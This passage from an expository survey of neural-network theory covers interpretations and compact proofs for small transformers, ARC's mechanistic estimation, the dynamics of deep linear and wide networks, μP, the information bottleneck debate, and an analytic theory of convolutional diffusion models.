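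More generally, α and γ can hide errors in an interpretation. Suppose a network computes 1/x at some step and an analyst claims it computes x. An α that takes reciprocals would make the two agree perfectly. Restricting α and γ to linear maps exposes this particular mistake, and Palumbo and colleagues accept that the axioms cannot expose it without some restriction. The axioms also do not require the interpretation to be short. A copy of the network with finely rounded activations would satisfy them, and the analyst could rule it out only by judging that nobody could read it.

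### Several explanations for one network

Even when a readable interpretation passes every check, other interpretations may pass too. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for these alternatives in networks small enough to search almost exhaustively. Their main example, a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

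They first searched for circuits, parts of the network that give the right answers with everything else removed, and found 85. For each circuit, they then tried to label every neuron as a logic gate, requiring each gate to be consistent with the gates that feed into it. This requirement is essentially component equivalence with no errors allowed. The circuits had 536 valid labellings on average, or 45,543 explanations in total.

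One neuron can have several labels. For example, a neuron that adds two binary inputs takes the values 0, 1 and 2. If we count everything above 0 as "true", the neuron is an "or" gate, and if we count only 2 as "true", it is an "and" gate. The gates in the next layer have to change to match, but often a consistent set exists for either choice.

Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for places in the network that, when altered, behave like the algorithm's steps. They tested only two candidate algorithms and found 159 places that matched perfectly, including some for each algorithm.

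Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network to compute several gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates. Méloux and colleagues also trained a network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and its last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits. These are toy networks, and nobody has counted explanations in a large transformer. But they argue, reasonably, that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger networks should show why.

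They are less sure that having so many explanations is a problem. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe different quantities but make identical predictions. If a theory only has to predict what a network will output, it doesn't matter which of the 45,543 explanations we pick. It does matter when we test whether a theory matches the network's internals, because a perfect score no longer shows that an explanation has found the network's own method. Choosing the explanation with the fewest parts did not settle the matter in their experiments either.

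### Proving that a network is accurate

Gross and colleagues instead judge an interpretation by how much it helps in proving something about the network. They trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each had one layer with a single attention head and no hidden neurons like those in the 2-SAT network. On average, they were right for 99.92 per cent of inputs.

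One can prove this by running the network on every input. There are 64⁴ (16,777,216) inputs, and running them all takes about 141 trillion arithmetic operations. This method can be used without understanding the network, and each number added to the sequence multiplies the number of inputs by 64.

Each network's attention head gives most weight to the largest number and copies it to the output. On average, each number receives about 3.4 times as much attention as a number that is smaller by one. For the inputs 30, 29, 28 and 26, the weights are roughly 72, 21, 6 and 1 per cent. The order of the numbers makes almost no difference.

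To turn this into a proof, Gross and colleagues write a program that calculates a lower bound on accuracy from a network's weights. They then prove that, for every network of this design, the program's result never exceeds the true accuracy, so only the calculation has to be repeated for each network.

The first way to shorten the proof relies on the attention head's output being a weighted average of what it copies from each position. If a mixture of smaller numbers can push the network toward a wrong answer, then repeating some single one of them would push it at least as far. So the proof only needs to check sequences with at most three different values, namely the largest number, the number in the last position and one other. That leaves at most 64³, or 262,144, combinations, times a small factor for repetitions. This reduces the computation to about 34 million operations, and the proven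 accuracy is still 95.3 per cent.

Shorter proofs use more of the interpretation. Because attention depends mostly on a number's size, numbers well below the largest receive little of it. The proof can treat them as a group and assume that the network copies whichever would do the most harm. It can also approximate the table of attention scores by a single pattern that depends only on size and is about 620 times stronger than the next one.

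| Proof | Operations | Average proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 141 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check sequences of up to three values | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Group the small numbers, with averaging | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Group the small numbers, without averaging | 2 million | 34.9% |

The averaging in the third row keeps the bound from being needlessly loose. If one part of the network adds −y to a score and another adds +y, where y runs from 0 to 10, the sum is always zero. But the lowest values of the two parts, taken separately, are −10 and 0, so a proof that uses them can show only that the sum is at least −10. Moving the average effect of y from one part to the other before taking the worst cases fixes this. Finding where this will help requires knowing which parts vary with which inputs, so understanding the network improves the bound without making the proof longer.

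Gross and colleagues devised 102 proof strategies by studying one network. The strategies also worked on the other 150, with the three-value bound typically varying by less than one percentage point. They also tested the approach on 604 networks that took sequences of other lengths. Tighter bounds generally took more computation. Among proofs of similar length, the bound was tighter for networks whose attention table was closer to the single pattern, so a bound also measures how well the interpretation fits.

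These proofs meet the demand for valid deduction as well as anything can, but they are compact mainly in how long they take to check. Gross and colleagues count the numbers a proof must still take from the network after making its structural assumptions. Brute force needs about a billion, 64 scores for each of the 16,777,216 inputs. The three-value proof needs about 16,000, and the shorter proofs need between 4,000 and 8,000. The network has only 8,320 weights, so the three-value proof needs about twice as many numbers as the network contains. Among the shorter proofs, the one that needs the fewest uses about half as many as the network contains. Gross and colleagues also report that the proofs did not lead to any qualitatively new insight into how the network works.

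### When small errors add up

Worst-case reasoning makes these proofs certain, but it also limits them. An interpretation leaves out small parts of the network that seem to be noise, and a proof must cover the most damaging form that noise could take. If 100 random errors of size 1 can each be positive or negative, their sum is typically about 10, but a proof must allow for a sum of 100.

In the transformers, the attention table is the product of four tables of weights, each close to a simple pattern. When Gross and colleagues simplified the four separately and allowed for the worst combination of the remaining differences, the possible error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the resulting bound on accuracy was useless. Another approximation gave a proven accuracy of 0.0003 per cent, which is valid but too low to be useful. They found no way to show that the errors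 cancel without multiplying out the full tables, a computation the proof was meant to avoid.

They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors stay small. If they are right, the problem will be worse in deeper networks, where the errors can combine again at each layer.

Later work has extended the method without removing this obstacle. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) reports proofs for networks that compute group operations such as modular addition. For a substantial fraction of the networks, the proven accuracy was close to the true accuracy. The attempt also showed that earlier interpretations of the same networks were incomplete, which is a good reason to attempt proofs even for networks that researchers think they understand. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs as a test for any explanation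 that describes causes inside a network.

People still have to write these proofs by hand. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) calls this the main bottleneck for larger models and proposes starting from a crosscoder, a second network trained to rewrite the first one's activations as a few readable features. A formal proof that starts from a crosscoder still requires a better understanding of what the attention heads copy.

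Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove a narrower guarantee. They certify that an observation about attention on one input, such as which words receive the most, holds for every input within a set distance of it. Their method covers complete transformer blocks, including a normalisation step that Gross and colleagues left out, but it gives no guarantee about accuracy over all inputs.

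### Estimates that need not be proofs

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work of Gross and colleagues, has taken another way around the problem of accumulating errors, which is to give up certainty. A mechanistic estimate, in ARC's terms, is a figure for a network's accuracy deduced from the weights without running the network on examples. Unlike a proof, it may rest on the assumption that leftover errors behave like ordinary noise, and it may be wrong.

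A simple case shows how this differs from sampling. Suppose a neuron multiplies two independent inputs by 3 and 4, adds the results and replaces negative sums with zero. If both inputs come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, the sum has a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²) = 5, and the neuron's average output is 5/√(2π), or about 1.99. An average of 100 random runs would typically miss this figure by about 0.3.

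It is much harder for a mechanistic method to beat sampling on a whole network. A thousand random inputs are enough to estimate an accuracy of 95 per cent to within about 0.7 percentage points, and this works for any network, whether or not anyone understands it. ARC conjectures that a mechanistic method can always do at least as well as sampling for the same amount of computing, given suitable advice about the network. *Competing with sampling* describes this "matching sampling principle", which ARC made the centre of its research in 2025.

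ARC's *AlgZoo*, published in January 2026, is a collection of networks for testing the idea, each with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. ARC worked mostly on those that find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. These are recurrent networks, which read one number at a time and update the same hidden neurons after each.

The smallest model that ARC describes has 10 parameters and reads two numbers, a and then b. Its task is to find the second-largest, which here is the smaller of the two. ARC worked out a perfect version by hand, using only the weights 1 and −1. After the model reads both numbers, one neuron holds b − a if that is positive and zero otherwise, and the other does the same for a − b. The score for the first position is b − a and the score for the second is a − b, so the position of the smaller number always gets the higher score.

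The trained network is an imperfect copy of this. Its two scores differ by an amount of the form ua − vb, where u and v take different values in six regions of the plane. In four regions, u and v need not be equal for the answer to be right. In the other two they should be equal, and they agree to about 1 part in 2,048, so the network makes errors only when a and b are very close. ARC calculated an error rate of about one in 13,000 inputs, which was very close to the measured rate. Estimating the rate by sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs.

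ARC also uses what it calls surprise accounting to judge when an explanation is complete. Each check in an explanation adds a number of bits to a total, according to how unlikely the result was in advance. A check with an even chance of succeeding adds 1 bit, and one with a 1 in 2,048 chance adds 11. Anything about the accuracy that the explanation leaves surprising adds bits too. ARC counts the explanation as complete if the total is no more than the number of bits that training put into selecting the network. For the 10-parameter network, the signs and rough sizes of the weights account for 14 bits, comparisons in the four easy regions for 4, and the two near-equalities for 22. ARC thinks this total of 40 bits plausibly matches the amount of selection done by training. This is a stricter version of the requirement that a theory be shorter than the model, although ARC has to guess the figure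 for training.

The next network has 32 parameters, reads three numbers and is right 98.5 per cent of the time. ARC roughly matched the efficiency of sampling by using approximate symmetries among the network's weights. It believes it "more-or-less" understands this network, but is less sure that the surprise accounting works out.

ARC's progress stopped at a network with 432 parameters that reads ten numbers. The network has 16 hidden neurons and an accuracy of 95.3 per cent. ARC could explain five of the neurons, which track quantities such as the largest number so far or the largest number with one position left out. The latter is useful because leaving out the largest number makes the second-largest the maximum. ARC used the same idea to build a network by hand, with 22 hidden neurons and an accuracy of 99 per cent.

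But most of the other 11 neurons have dense connections that do not fit this pattern, and ARC could not match them to neurons in its handmade network. It also could not handle the errors in its approximations, which grow as the neurons become more complicated. So ARC could explain how a network might do the task, and part of how this one does it, but could not deduce the figure of 95.3 per cent. ARC wrote that even doing as well as sampling on this network would be a major research breakthrough. Language models, which can do the same task easily, have billions of parameters.

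ARC's clearest success so far is with untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) studies multilayer perceptrons, plain networks of stacked layers, with random weights. Without running the network, the method calculates the mean, variance and other summary statistics of the activations layer by layer, much as in the example with weights 3 and 4. For wide networks, it estimates the expected output more accurately than sampling does with the same amount of arithmetic.

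Random weights make this easier because truly random errors tend to cancel in a way mathematicians can calculate. Training introduces structure, and *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes the extension to trained networks as work in progress. To allow for this structure, the conjecture about matching sampling assumes that the method also receives information about how training selected the weights. If ARC turns out to need that information, even a derivation from the weights will have to rely on an account of training.

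## Linear and very wide networks: training derived from its equations

Training is easiest to explain when its equations can be solved. Researchers have solved them for deep linear networks, which have several layers but no nonlinear function between them, and for networks with so many neurons in each layer that their average behaviour becomes predictable. In both cases, they take the architecture, the data and gradient descent as given and derive what the network will compute at each moment of training.

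### Deep linear networks

Without its nonlinear rule σ, a two-layer network is f(x) = W₂W₁x. The two tables of weights multiply into a single table, so the network cannot compute anything that one layer could not. It trains differently, however, because the speed at which each layer changes depends on the current weights of the other. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning in deep linear neural networks*, solved the equations under four assumptions:

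- The inputs are whitened, meaning that they are uncorrelated and vary equally.
- The steps of gradient descent are small enough to treat training as continuous in time.
- The starting weights are small, and equally strong in both layers.
- The starting weights are aligned with the data, so that different patterns pass through the network without interfering with one another.

The patterns come from a singular value decomposition, which splits the correlations between inputs and desired outputs into separate modes. Each mode links one combination of inputs to one combination of outputs, and its strength s measures how strongly the two go together. Let a be the weight that the first layer gives to a mode and b the weight that the second layer gives it. The network's response to the mode is u = ab, the remaining error is s − ab, and gradient descent gives

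τ·da/dt = b(s − ab) and τ·db/dt = a(s − ab),

where τ sets the time scale and is larger when the learning rate is smaller. Since u = ab and the two weights are equal, these combine into

τ·du/dt = 2u(s − u).

The growth rate depends on u itself as well as on the remaining error. A weak mode therefore grows slowly at first, then quickly, and slows again as it approaches s. The time it takes to reach half of its final strength is

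t = (τ/2s) ln[(s − u(0))/u(0)].

With τ = 1 and u(0) = 0.01, a mode with s = 2 is half learned at t ≈ 1.32, when a mode with s = 1 has reached only 12 per cent of its final strength. The weaker mode is half learned at t ≈ 2.30. The network learns stronger modes first because it has a second layer. In a linear network with one layer, the equation is τ·du/dt = s − u, and both modes are half learned at almost the same time, t ≈ 0.69 for s = 2 and t ≈ 0.68 for s = 1.

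### Animals before canaries

*A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) later used this solution to study how knowledge of living things might develop. An example adapted from that paper has four items: a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. Suppose that all four grow, the animals move, the plants have roots, and each item has one property of its own (flying, swimming, bark or petals). The strongest mode, with s = √7 ≈ 2.65, represents what all four have in common. The next, with s = √3 ≈ 1.73, separates animals from plants. Two weaker modes, each with s = 1, separate the canary from the salmon and the oak from the rose.

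With τ and u(0) as before, these modes are half learned at about t = 1.05, 1.49 and 2.30. For a while the network can tell animals from plants but is still poor at telling animals apart. Its score for "a salmon can fly" rises from roughly 0 to about 0.30 at t = 1.8, then falls back towards 0. Saxe and colleagues compare such errors to the false beliefs that children can hold firmly before their ideas suddenly reorganise.

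Real networks don't start with weights aligned to their data, so the fourth assumption needs testing. In their earlier paper, Saxe and colleagues trained a linear network from small random weights, and a second network that used tanh, a nonlinear function that squeezes every number into the range from −1 to 1. The data consisted of 32 inputs, each with 1,000 features generated from a branching tree. The formula approximated the learning curves of both networks reasonably well, although tanh and competition between modes caused some delay. They cautioned that the agreement for the nonlinear network was "likely to be problem dependent".

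Other evidence supports this order of learning. Saxe and colleagues cite an older nonlinear network that learned to separate animals from plants, then birds from fish and trees from flowers, then individual items. Because that network came before the theory, the theory explains a known result rather than predicting it, though the one-layer equation would not have produced that result. Simon cites several studies in which nonlinear networks learned simpler functions before more complex ones. The order that Kunin and colleagues derived for the frequencies in modular addition has the same general form.

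The theory is much shorter than the network because it needs only the modes, their strengths and a starting value. It also describes the hidden layer throughout training, up to a rotation that doesn't affect the output. But with enough hidden neurons, the fully trained network computes only what ordinary linear regression would. Beyond that result, the theory gives the path and timing of training, and therefore what the network would do if someone stopped training early.

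According to *Neural networks* (2023), a review of the field, the gold standard would be an exact solution for networks of any depth and data of any structure. The linear theory falls well short of this, since a linear network cannot even learn XOR. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) tries to close part of the gap by using linear networks as modules in a theory of ReLU networks.

One exact result extends to nonlinear networks. In the equations for a and b, the quantity a² − b² never changes, because a² and b² grow at the same rate. This follows from a symmetry, since doubling a and halving b leaves the output the same. ReLU neurons have this symmetry too, so when steps are infinitesimal, the sum of the squares of a ReLU neuron's incoming weights, minus the same sum for its outgoing weights, stays constant throughout training. Simon compares such results to conservation laws in physics, and notes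 that ordinary training with finite steps and random batches of data breaks them only weakly and in predictable ways.

### The neural tangent kernel

A different simplification keeps the nonlinear rule but assumes that the weights hardly move. If w₀ is the list of starting weights, then for weights w close to w₀ the output is approximately

f(x; w) ≈ f(x; w₀) + ∇f(x; w₀)·(w − w₀),

where ∇f lists how much the output changes with each weight. This function is linear in the weights but can be highly nonlinear in the input. Suppose that the loss is half the sum of squared errors on training examples xᵢ with targets yᵢ. Continuous gradient descent then changes the output for any input x at the rate

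df(x)/dt = −Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ)(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ), with K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; w₀)·∇f(x′; w₀).

The neural tangent kernel (NTK), K(x, x′), measures how much training on x′ changes the output for x. Suppose the network starts with an output of 0 everywhere and has a single training example, x₁, with a target of 1. If K(x₁, x₁) = 2 and K(x, x₁) = 1, the output for x rises half as fast as the output for x₁, so training ends with 1 for x₁ and 0.5 for x. With many examples, the calculation becomes kernel regression, a standard statistical method.

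Several groups have also derived the expected test error, the error on new inputs. The kernel splits the correct function into independent patterns, each with an eigenvalue λ that determines how easily the network learns it. After the network has fitted n examples without noise, the fraction of each pattern that it recovers is on average about

λ/(λ + κ),

where κ takes whatever value makes the fractions add up to n. The network has in effect a budget of n to divide among the patterns, and patterns with large eigenvalues get the most. The predicted test error is proportional to the sum of the squares of what is missing from each pattern.

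These predictions come from the architecture, the starting weights and the data, without any measurement of the trained network, and Simon reports that they closely match experiments on networks of this kind. The length of the theory depends on the question. Predicting the test error requires only the eigenvalues and the make-up of the correct function, but predicting the output for a particular photograph requires the kernel between every pair of training examples, which for 50,000 examples is a table of 2.5 billion entries.

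### Lazy networks and feature learning

The weights hardly move during training if the network is wide enough and has the right scaling. Suppose a network has one hidden layer of N neurons, and its output is their weighted sum multiplied by 1/√N. Each weight typically changes by about 1/√N during training, so each neuron changes the output by about 1/N, and all N neurons together change it by about 1. In a layer of 10,000 neurons, a typical weight moves by about 0.01 while the output changes by about 1. The approximation becomes exact as N goes to infinity. Researchers call such networks lazy because their hidden features, the combinations of inputs that the neurons respond to, stay almost as they were at the start.

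This is also why the theory fails for many real networks. Suppose the input consists of 100 numbers, each +1 or −1 at random, and the correct output is the product of the first two. The kernel of a very wide, fully connected lazy network treats all inputs alike, so all 4,950 products of two different inputs have the same eigenvalue. The budget for 500 examples is 500, so the network can recover at most 500/4,950, about 10 per cent, of the correct function. A network whose features can change may strengthen its connections to the first two inputs and need far fewer examples.

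Simon cites proofs that feature-learning networks need fewer examples than kernel methods when the correct output depends on only a few directions in the input. *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, a 2026 essay by a critic of the field, calls the NTK beautiful but "definitely not how neural networks learn", and notes that small networks have outperformed their own tangent kernels. The NTK approximation still has some uses. According to Simon, recent evidence suggests that fine-tuning a language model (training it a little further for a particular purpose) changes it almost linearly.

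Around 2018, several groups found another limit, in which the multiplier is 1/N. Each neuron contributes so little that the output can't change substantially unless the neurons' weights do.

| | Lazy limit | Feature-learning limit |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplier on the output | 1/√N | 1/N |
| Typical change in a weight | About 1/√N | About 1 |
| Hidden features | Almost fixed | Change during training |
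| Kernel | Fixed at the start | Changes during training |

In this second limit, a theory can describe the distribution of weights across all neurons instead of each neuron separately. Its equations are harder to solve and generally do not reduce to a single formula for the test error.

The multiplier matters at ordinary widths too. Simon reproduces an experiment in which a network of 200 neurons learned to imitate one with three. With a small multiplier, the weights grew and gathered around the directions of the three neurons, but with a multiplier 300 times larger, they barely moved. The loss fell in both cases, so it was not enough to distinguish the network that had learned the features from the one that had not.

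### Carrying a learning rate from small networks to large ones

The clearest practical success of the theory of wide networks has been in choosing learning rates. Engineers usually find a good learning rate by trial and error. This takes a lot of compute for a large network, and the best rate for a small network may be wrong for a large one.

To see why, suppose the output is a sum over N hidden neurons with activations of about 1, and consider one step of gradient descent on the output weights alone. Each weight changes in proportion to the learning rate η, and all N changes push the output in the same direction, so the output changes in proportion to ηN. If a rate of 0.1 suits 100 neurons, 10,000 neurons need a rate of 0.001, because keeping it at 0.1 would make the change in output 100 times too large.

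The mathematician Greg Yang and colleagues worked out the corresponding rules for all the layers of a deep network. They wrote the learning rate as η = η₀ × widthᶜ and calculated which exponents c would keep training stable while allowing features to change. These rules are called the maximal update parameterisation, or μP. In experiments on transformers of different widths, the best η₀ stayed nearly constant under μP, while the best learning rate under the standard rules fell as the networks became wider. An engineer can therefore tune η₀ on a small network and use the same value for a large one.

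The theory gives the exponents, but η₀ is fitted. The derivation also concerns the limit of infinite width, and Simon accepts that it does not fully explain why the method works so well at the widths engineers use. The method's success at those widths depends on how quickly the best settings stabilise as width increases, which researchers are still working out. Even so, this is a prediction about networks that nobody has yet trained, and a wrong prediction would waste a great deal of computing.

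### The information bottleneck

A general theory of training can also be wrong. In 2017, Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Naftali Tishby claimed that networks learn in two phases. A network first fits its training data. Its hidden layers then compress the inputs by discarding information that does not help to predict the label. Their account, known as the information bottleneck theory, attributes a network's ability to generalise to this compression.

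Saxe and a different group of colleagues tested the claim in 2018 by changing the networks. The original experiments had used tanh and measured information by sorting activations into bins. For the inputs 0.5, 1 and 2, a neuron that computes tanh(wx) with w = 1 has activations of 0.46, 0.76 and 0.96, which fall into different bins of width 0.1. At w = 10, all three activations are above 0.99 and fall into one bin, so the measured information drops to zero. A ReLU neuron with w = 10 would give 5, 10 and 20, which remain distinct. Growing weights can therefore produce apparent compression in a tanh network whether or not the network generalises.

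In the group's experiments, ReLU networks mostly showed no compression phase but still generalised. The group also tested linear networks, for which it could calculate the information exactly, and again found that a network could generalise without compressing.

Tishby and Shwartz-Ziv replied that the group had estimated the information poorly, and that ReLU networks do compress when it is measured properly. The reply is partly persuasive, because the measured information depends heavily on the method. If a network without noise gives every input a different set of activations, its hidden layer loses no information, and compression appears only after someone adds noise or chooses bins. But this dependence also makes the original theory harder to test, and the reply does not address the linear networks, where no binning was needed.

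Schuster and Boge see the information bottleneck as an attempt to give many networks a single explanation, but note that it has turned out to apply to only a limited class of them. Simon still expects some account of learning as compression to succeed, if someone can show how training causes the compression.

### Learning mechanics

In April 2026, Simon and 13 co-authors argued that results like these are the beginnings of a single science called learning mechanics. They presented five lines of evidence, each of which leaves a large question open.

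| Line of evidence | Example | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| Settings that researchers can solve | Deep linear networks, the NTK | A general solution for networks that are nonlinear in both weights and inputs |
| Limits | Infinite width | Whether real networks are approximations to infinite ones |
| Simple empirical laws | The edge of stability | Why curvature rises during training |
| Understanding of training settings | μP | Whether theory can remove the need for tuning altogether |
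| Universal behaviour | Similar representations in different networks | How to measure similarity |

The edge of stability is an example of a derived threshold that also appears in measurements. Near the bottom of a valley with curvature λ, the loss is ½λw², and a step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies w by 1 − ηλ. If λ is greater than 2/η, w overshoots by more at every step. With a learning rate of 0.01, this happens when the curvature is above 200. In experiments that used all the training data at every step, the sharpest curvature of the loss typically rose to about 2/η and then hovered there. Theorists have since explained that it stays there because the oscillations move the weights towards flatter regions. They have also proved that curvature rises in deep linear networks, but have no quantitative explanation of the rise in realistic nonlinear ones.

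Simon's seven aims are for the theory to be fundamental, mathematical, predictive, comprehensive, intuitive, useful and humble. "Fundamental" means derived from training, with any temporary assumptions about the weights explained later. "Comprehensive" means covering the training process, the hidden representations and the final weights together, though not in every detail. "Humble" means explicit about where the theory stops working.

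Learning mechanics also deals mostly with aggregate statistics, such as the average loss or the largest curvature, and aims for accurate predictions of typical behaviour rather than worst-case guarantees. Physicists similarly predict the pressure of a gas without following each molecule. This approach avoids the problem that Gross and colleagues could not overcome, which was that their proofs had to allow for the most damaging combination of small errors. But we cannot tell from an aggregate such as the average loss whether a particular network recognises cows by the grass around them.

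### Decades of effort

The most obvious objection to the project is that capable people have worked on a theory of neural networks for decades without finding one. Confidence fell further after a 2016 paper, *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, showed that networks can fit random labels. Classical theory had tried to guarantee good results on new data by limiting a model's flexibility, and such guarantees mean little for a model that can fit anything. *The paper that killed deep learning theory* credits this result with ending the optimism of the time, though it admits some exaggeration.

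Simon answers that deep learning became successful only recently, and that large networks have revealed regularities that earlier theorists could not have observed. Experiments are quick, so theorists can check ideas almost at once. The field has also attracted many more people, from physics, neuroscience and elsewhere. Other major sciences took several decades to develop. These points make the failure so far weak evidence against a theory, but they give little reason to expect success. Simon has to rely on the five lines of evidence for that.

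A review on the Alignment Forum, *quick paper review*, found that evidence unconvincing. It objects that learning mechanics has mainly explained already known phenomena, and that engineers who train language models report little use for it. The review adds that even μP could have come from experiment or a toy model, and that learning mechanics has no prospect of identifying the algorithm that a particular network has learned.

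This last objection is too strong for small networks. Simon's solvable settings include work on modular addition by Morwani and colleagues and by Kunin and colleagues, who derived much of the algorithm from assumptions about training. The objection does hold for large networks, and Simon largely concedes it by leaving questions of meaning to mechanistic interpretability. The complaint about toy models seems misplaced, since a rule that follows from a simple model is still a derived rule.

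Within days, *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)* partly retracted the criticism. The reviewer had read further and found that μP rests on years of earlier work about how signals pass through wide random networks. The reviewer accepted that this work had made cumulative progress and falsifiable predictions that held in practice. But according to the essay, researchers are still far from establishing why training finds solutions that generalise or which features a given network will learn.

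Some readers think the missing part is a theory of the data. In a discussion of the review, one commenter argued that sophisticated theories of training have been hard to connect to the most advanced models because the relevant complexity lies in the data. The reviewer replied that the training procedure must matter as well, since a rock learns nothing from any amount of data. Simon wants theories of both training and data. *thoughts on learning mechanics*, a sympathetic essay by a researcher in the area, reports no satisfying theory of data so far. The closest candidate it mentions is the single-index model, in which the correct output depends on the input only through one weighted sum.

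## Image diffusion models: outputs predicted from two assumptions

Diffusion models are networks that turn random noise into pictures. In *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, Kamb and Ganguli (2025) tried to predict the exact picture that a trained diffusion model would produce from a given sample of noise. Their theory needs only the training pictures, two assumptions about how the network treats each pixel, and one setting that they measured on the network. It uses every training picture, whereas theories of linear and very wide networks usually summarise the data in a few modes or eigenvalues.

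### From noise to a picture

To train a diffusion model, a program takes a training picture, dims it and adds random noise to every pixel:

noisy picture = √ᾱ × original + √(1 − ᾱ) × noise.

The number ᾱ runs from 1, which leaves the picture intact, down to 0, which leaves only noise. The network takes the noisy picture and the noise level and estimates the noise. Its loss is the squared error of this estimate. To generate a picture, the program starts from pure noise and uses the network's estimates to remove a little of it at each of many steps. Kamb and Ganguli use a version of this procedure that adds no randomness along the way, so the same starting noise always produces the same picture.

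Estimating the noise amounts to estimating the score function, ∇ log p, where p is the probability density of noisy pictures at a given noise level. The score gives the direction of change that makes a noisy picture more probable. If η̂ is the best estimate of the noise, the score is −η̂/√(1 − ᾱ).

### Why a perfect model would only copy

For a finite training set, one can write down the best possible estimate without training anything. The guess with the lowest squared error is an average of the possible answers, each weighted by its probability. Here the possible answers are the training pictures, and a training picture y gets a weight proportional to

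exp(−‖z − √ᾱ y‖² / 2(1 − ᾱ)),

where z is the noisy picture and ‖z − √ᾱ y‖² adds up the squared differences between pixels.

Suppose the training set is two strips of four pixels, 0000 and 1111, and the noisy strip is (0.9, 0.2, 0.7, 0.8). To keep the arithmetic simple, this example leaves out the dimming and uses a noise variance of 0.25. The squared distance is 1.98 to 0000 and 0.78 to 1111, so 1111 gets a weight of about 0.92 and the best estimate for every pixel is 0.92. The next step moves the whole strip towards 1111, which raises the weight of 1111 further, and the process ends at exactly 1111. Other samples of noise end at 0000, but every sample ends at one of the two training strips.

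With any finite training set, a diffusion model that met its training objective perfectly could only reproduce training pictures. Real models sometimes do this, but they also produce many pictures far from anything in the training set, so they must be failing at the objective in some orderly way.

### Locality and equivariance

Kamb and Ganguli trace the failure to the design of convolutional networks. A convolutional layer calculates each value from a small neighbourhood, such as 3 × 3 pixels, and uses the same weights everywhere in the picture. This suggests two assumptions:

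- Locality: the estimate for a pixel depends only on a patch of the noisy picture around it.
- Equivariance: the same rule applies at every position, so shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount.

The theory also assumes that training finds the best estimate these limits allow, though this assumption gets less attention. Like the margin theorem for modular addition, the theory does not model gradient descent.

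Under the two limits, the best estimate is still a weighted average, but over patches instead of whole pictures. Let p be the noisy patch around a pixel, q a patch of the same size from anywhere in the training pictures, and q₀ the middle pixel of q. Then

estimate = Σ w(q) q₀, where w(q) = exp(−‖p − √ᾱ q‖² / 2(1 − ᾱ)) / Σ exp(−‖p − √ᾱ q′‖² / 2(1 − ᾱ)),

and both sums run over all the training patches. The score at that pixel is (√ᾱ × estimate − current value) / (1 − ᾱ). Kamb and Ganguli call the resulting generator the equivariant local score (ELS) machine. If we drop equivariance, the training patches may come only from the same position as p, and the generator is the local score (LS) machine.

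Convolutional networks commonly surround an image with zeros, and a patch that includes some of these zeros indicates its distance from the edge. The ELS machine compares such a patch only with training patches at the same distance from the edge.

With one-pixel patches, the noisy strip from the earlier example comes out differently. The second pixel, at 0.2, is closer to 0 than to 1, so its estimate is 0.23, while the estimates for the others are 0.83, 0.69 and 0.77. The strip ends as 1011, which is not in the training set. Each pixel settles at 0 or 1 regardless of the rest, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible strips. A second training set, with 0011 as its only strip, separates the effects of the two assumptions. (A strip that shifts off one end re-enters at the other.)

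| Limits on the estimate | Strips possible after training on 0000 and 1111 | Strips possible after training on 0011 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1 |
| Equivariance only | 2 | 4 |
| Locality only, one-pixel patches | 16 | 1 |
| Both, one-pixel patches | 16 | 16 |

Larger patches allow fewer strips. With three-pixel patches, the first training set and the ends of the strip joined, each pixel must match at least one of its neighbours, so only six strips are possible: 0000, 1111, 0011, 0110, 1100 and 1001. Kamb and Ganguli prove that, in general, if the process settles down, every pixel of the finished picture equals the middle pixel of the training patch that most resembles the pixel's surroundings. They describe such a picture as a mosaic of training patches.

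### Comparing the pictures one by one

Kamb and Ganguli trained two kinds of convolutional network, an eight-layer ResNet and a UNet, which processes a picture at several resolutions, on four standard collections of small pictures: handwritten digits (MNIST), clothes (FashionMNIST), photographs of animals and vehicles (CIFAR10) and faces (CelebA). For each combination of network and collection, they drew 100 samples of noise, gave the same samples to the theory and the network, and compared each pair of resulting pictures pixel by pixel using r². An r² of 1 means the theory's picture accounts for all the variation among the network's pixels. As a baseline, they ran the perfect model, which only copies its training pictures.

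| Pictures | ResNet: theory | ResNet: copying | UNet: theory | UNet: copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| FashionMNIST | 0.94 | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| CIFAR10 | 0.95 | 0.42 | 0.90 | 0.41 |
| CelebA | 0.96 | 0.47 | 0.90 | 0.55 |

These values are medians. The theoretical predictions come from the ELS machine, except for the UNet trained on faces, where the LS machine did better (0.90 against 0.85). The baseline matters most for clothes, where copying a training picture scores 0.80 for the UNet. The CIFAR10 result is more impressive because copying does badly there.

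The theory also reproduces some of the networks' mistakes. Networks trained on images of clothes sometimes produced trousers with three legs or tops with three sleeves, and the ELS machine produced the same garments from the same noise. In the late steps, when such details form, the machine uses patches less than about five pixels wide, so whether a leg appears in one place cannot depend on how many legs there are elsewhere.

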